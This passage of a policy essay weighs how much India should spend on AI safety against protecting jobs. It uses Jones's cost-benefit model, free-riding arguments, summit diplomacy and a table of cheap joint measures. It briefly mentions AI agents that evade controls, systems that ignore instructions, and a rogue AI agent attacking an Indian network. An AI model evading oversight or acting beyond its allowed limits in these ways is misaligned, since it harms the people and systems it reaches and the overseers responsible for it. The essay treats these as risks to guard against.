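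India's share of the world's money is much smaller than its share of the people at risk. Jones's 2025 model shows why this matters. Across millions of simulations with different assumptions, the best amount for the United States to spend on reducing AI's existential risk averages about 8% of GDP a year. These simulations place no value on future generations. In about a third of them, the best amount is zero, usually because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

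In Jones's model, spending nothing is best when the effectiveness of the spending, multiplied by how much people would pay to remove the avoidable risk, is below 1. In his main American example the result is 3. In a country where people value life at two-thirds as many years' consumption, as in the logarithmic example above, it would be about 2. India's economy is also far smaller than America's, so the same share of GDP would buy much less research, and Indian researchers have less access to the most powerful systems. These disadvantages could easily bring the result below 1, in which case the model's best choice for India, if it acted alone, might be to spend nothing on frontier safety research.

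This is the best economic argument for leaving the problem to richer countries, but it works only if they do enough, and Jones thinks it very likely that they are spending too little on it. AI companies receive much of the profit from a powerful model, while the whole world shares the danger. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips, which India currently subsidises, to pay for safety research. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision to release a transformative AI may fall to a few people with an exceptionally high tolerance for risk, in which case Indians' safety would depend on people willing to take more risk than they are.

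Using its influence would also cost India much less than funding research. India co-chaired one AI summit and hosted the next, so it can ask for independent testing of frontier models, or offer to contribute to a joint research fund if other countries do. A conditional offer would address the free-riding problem because India's money would bring in other countries' money too.

India's record as a host is mixed evidence of its influence. The Delhi summit produced no firm commitments on catastrophic risk, but its organisers had wanted less emphasis on safety. If India can help move the agenda away from safety, it probably has some power to help move it back. A few diplomats and technical advisers would cost little compared with a retraining programme, although the American and Chinese governments might not listen to them.

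Free-riding is a much worse strategy against misuse. American police will not protect a pensioner in Lucknow from a cloned-voice scam in Hindi, and a foreign laboratory will not repair an Indian hospital's computers after a cyberattack. Most of the benefit of defending Indian targets goes to Indians, so India has good reason to pay for these defences whatever other countries do. The same defences would help if a rogue AI agent attacked an Indian network, since it would probably use many of the methods human hackers use.

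### Priority and neglect

A government can put jobs first and still spend some money on AI safety. It gets the most from its budget by funding each problem until another rupee would do more good elsewhere. The first few projects on a neglected problem are often the most useful, so safety can deserve some money even if jobs deserve far more.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher government spending on preventing catastrophes, including those from AI. Their argument does not rely on giving great weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, since a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would kill people who are alive today. It therefore answers the complaint that concern about catastrophe sacrifices today's poor for the distant future. By this standard, the 0.2% of India's main AI programme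 set aside for safety looks too low.

Their case is harder to apply to expensive frontier research in India, for the reasons above. It applies better to measures that are cheap or also help with jobs, including the following.

| Measure | Benefit for workers | Benefit for safety | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before AI takes over important work | Stops employers from replacing staff with systems that are not ready | Finds dangerous faults before wide use | Does not cover tests inside foreign laboratories |
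| Make companies report serious AI failures | Shows which jobs still need people | Gives early warning of agents that evade controls | Companies may hide failures |
| Train software testers to evaluate AI | Gives some IT workers a new use for their skills | Increases the number of people who can inspect AI | Would replace only a small share of lost jobs |
| Improve disease monitoring | Reduces lost income from ordinary outbreaks | Could detect an engineered disease sooner | Does nothing about loss of control |
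| Give income support to people who lose work | Protects households during layoffs | Lets people stay at home during a pandemic | Expensive |

When the government's AI Governance and Economic Group decides which uses of AI to deploy, pilot or defer, it could also ask for a safety test, at little extra cost. A system that gives dangerous advice or ignores instructions would stay in the pilot group, which would also delay the loss of the jobs it was meant to replace.

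Some economic research supports this kind of caution. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and the people who profit from it don't bear all the harm. Slow adoption lets people learn about the harms before they become hard to reverse. It would also give workers more time to retrain, although India would have to wait longer for any gains in health care and productivity.

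Some measures help with employment but do little for AI safety. A course that teaches graduates to use chatbots may get them jobs without making the chatbots any safer. A tax on automation could save jobs at an Indian bank without affecting frontier AI laboratories. When money is short, the government would have to choose between such measures and safety work, and it could reasonably choose jobs more often. It has much less reason to reject a safety test that also keeps people in work.
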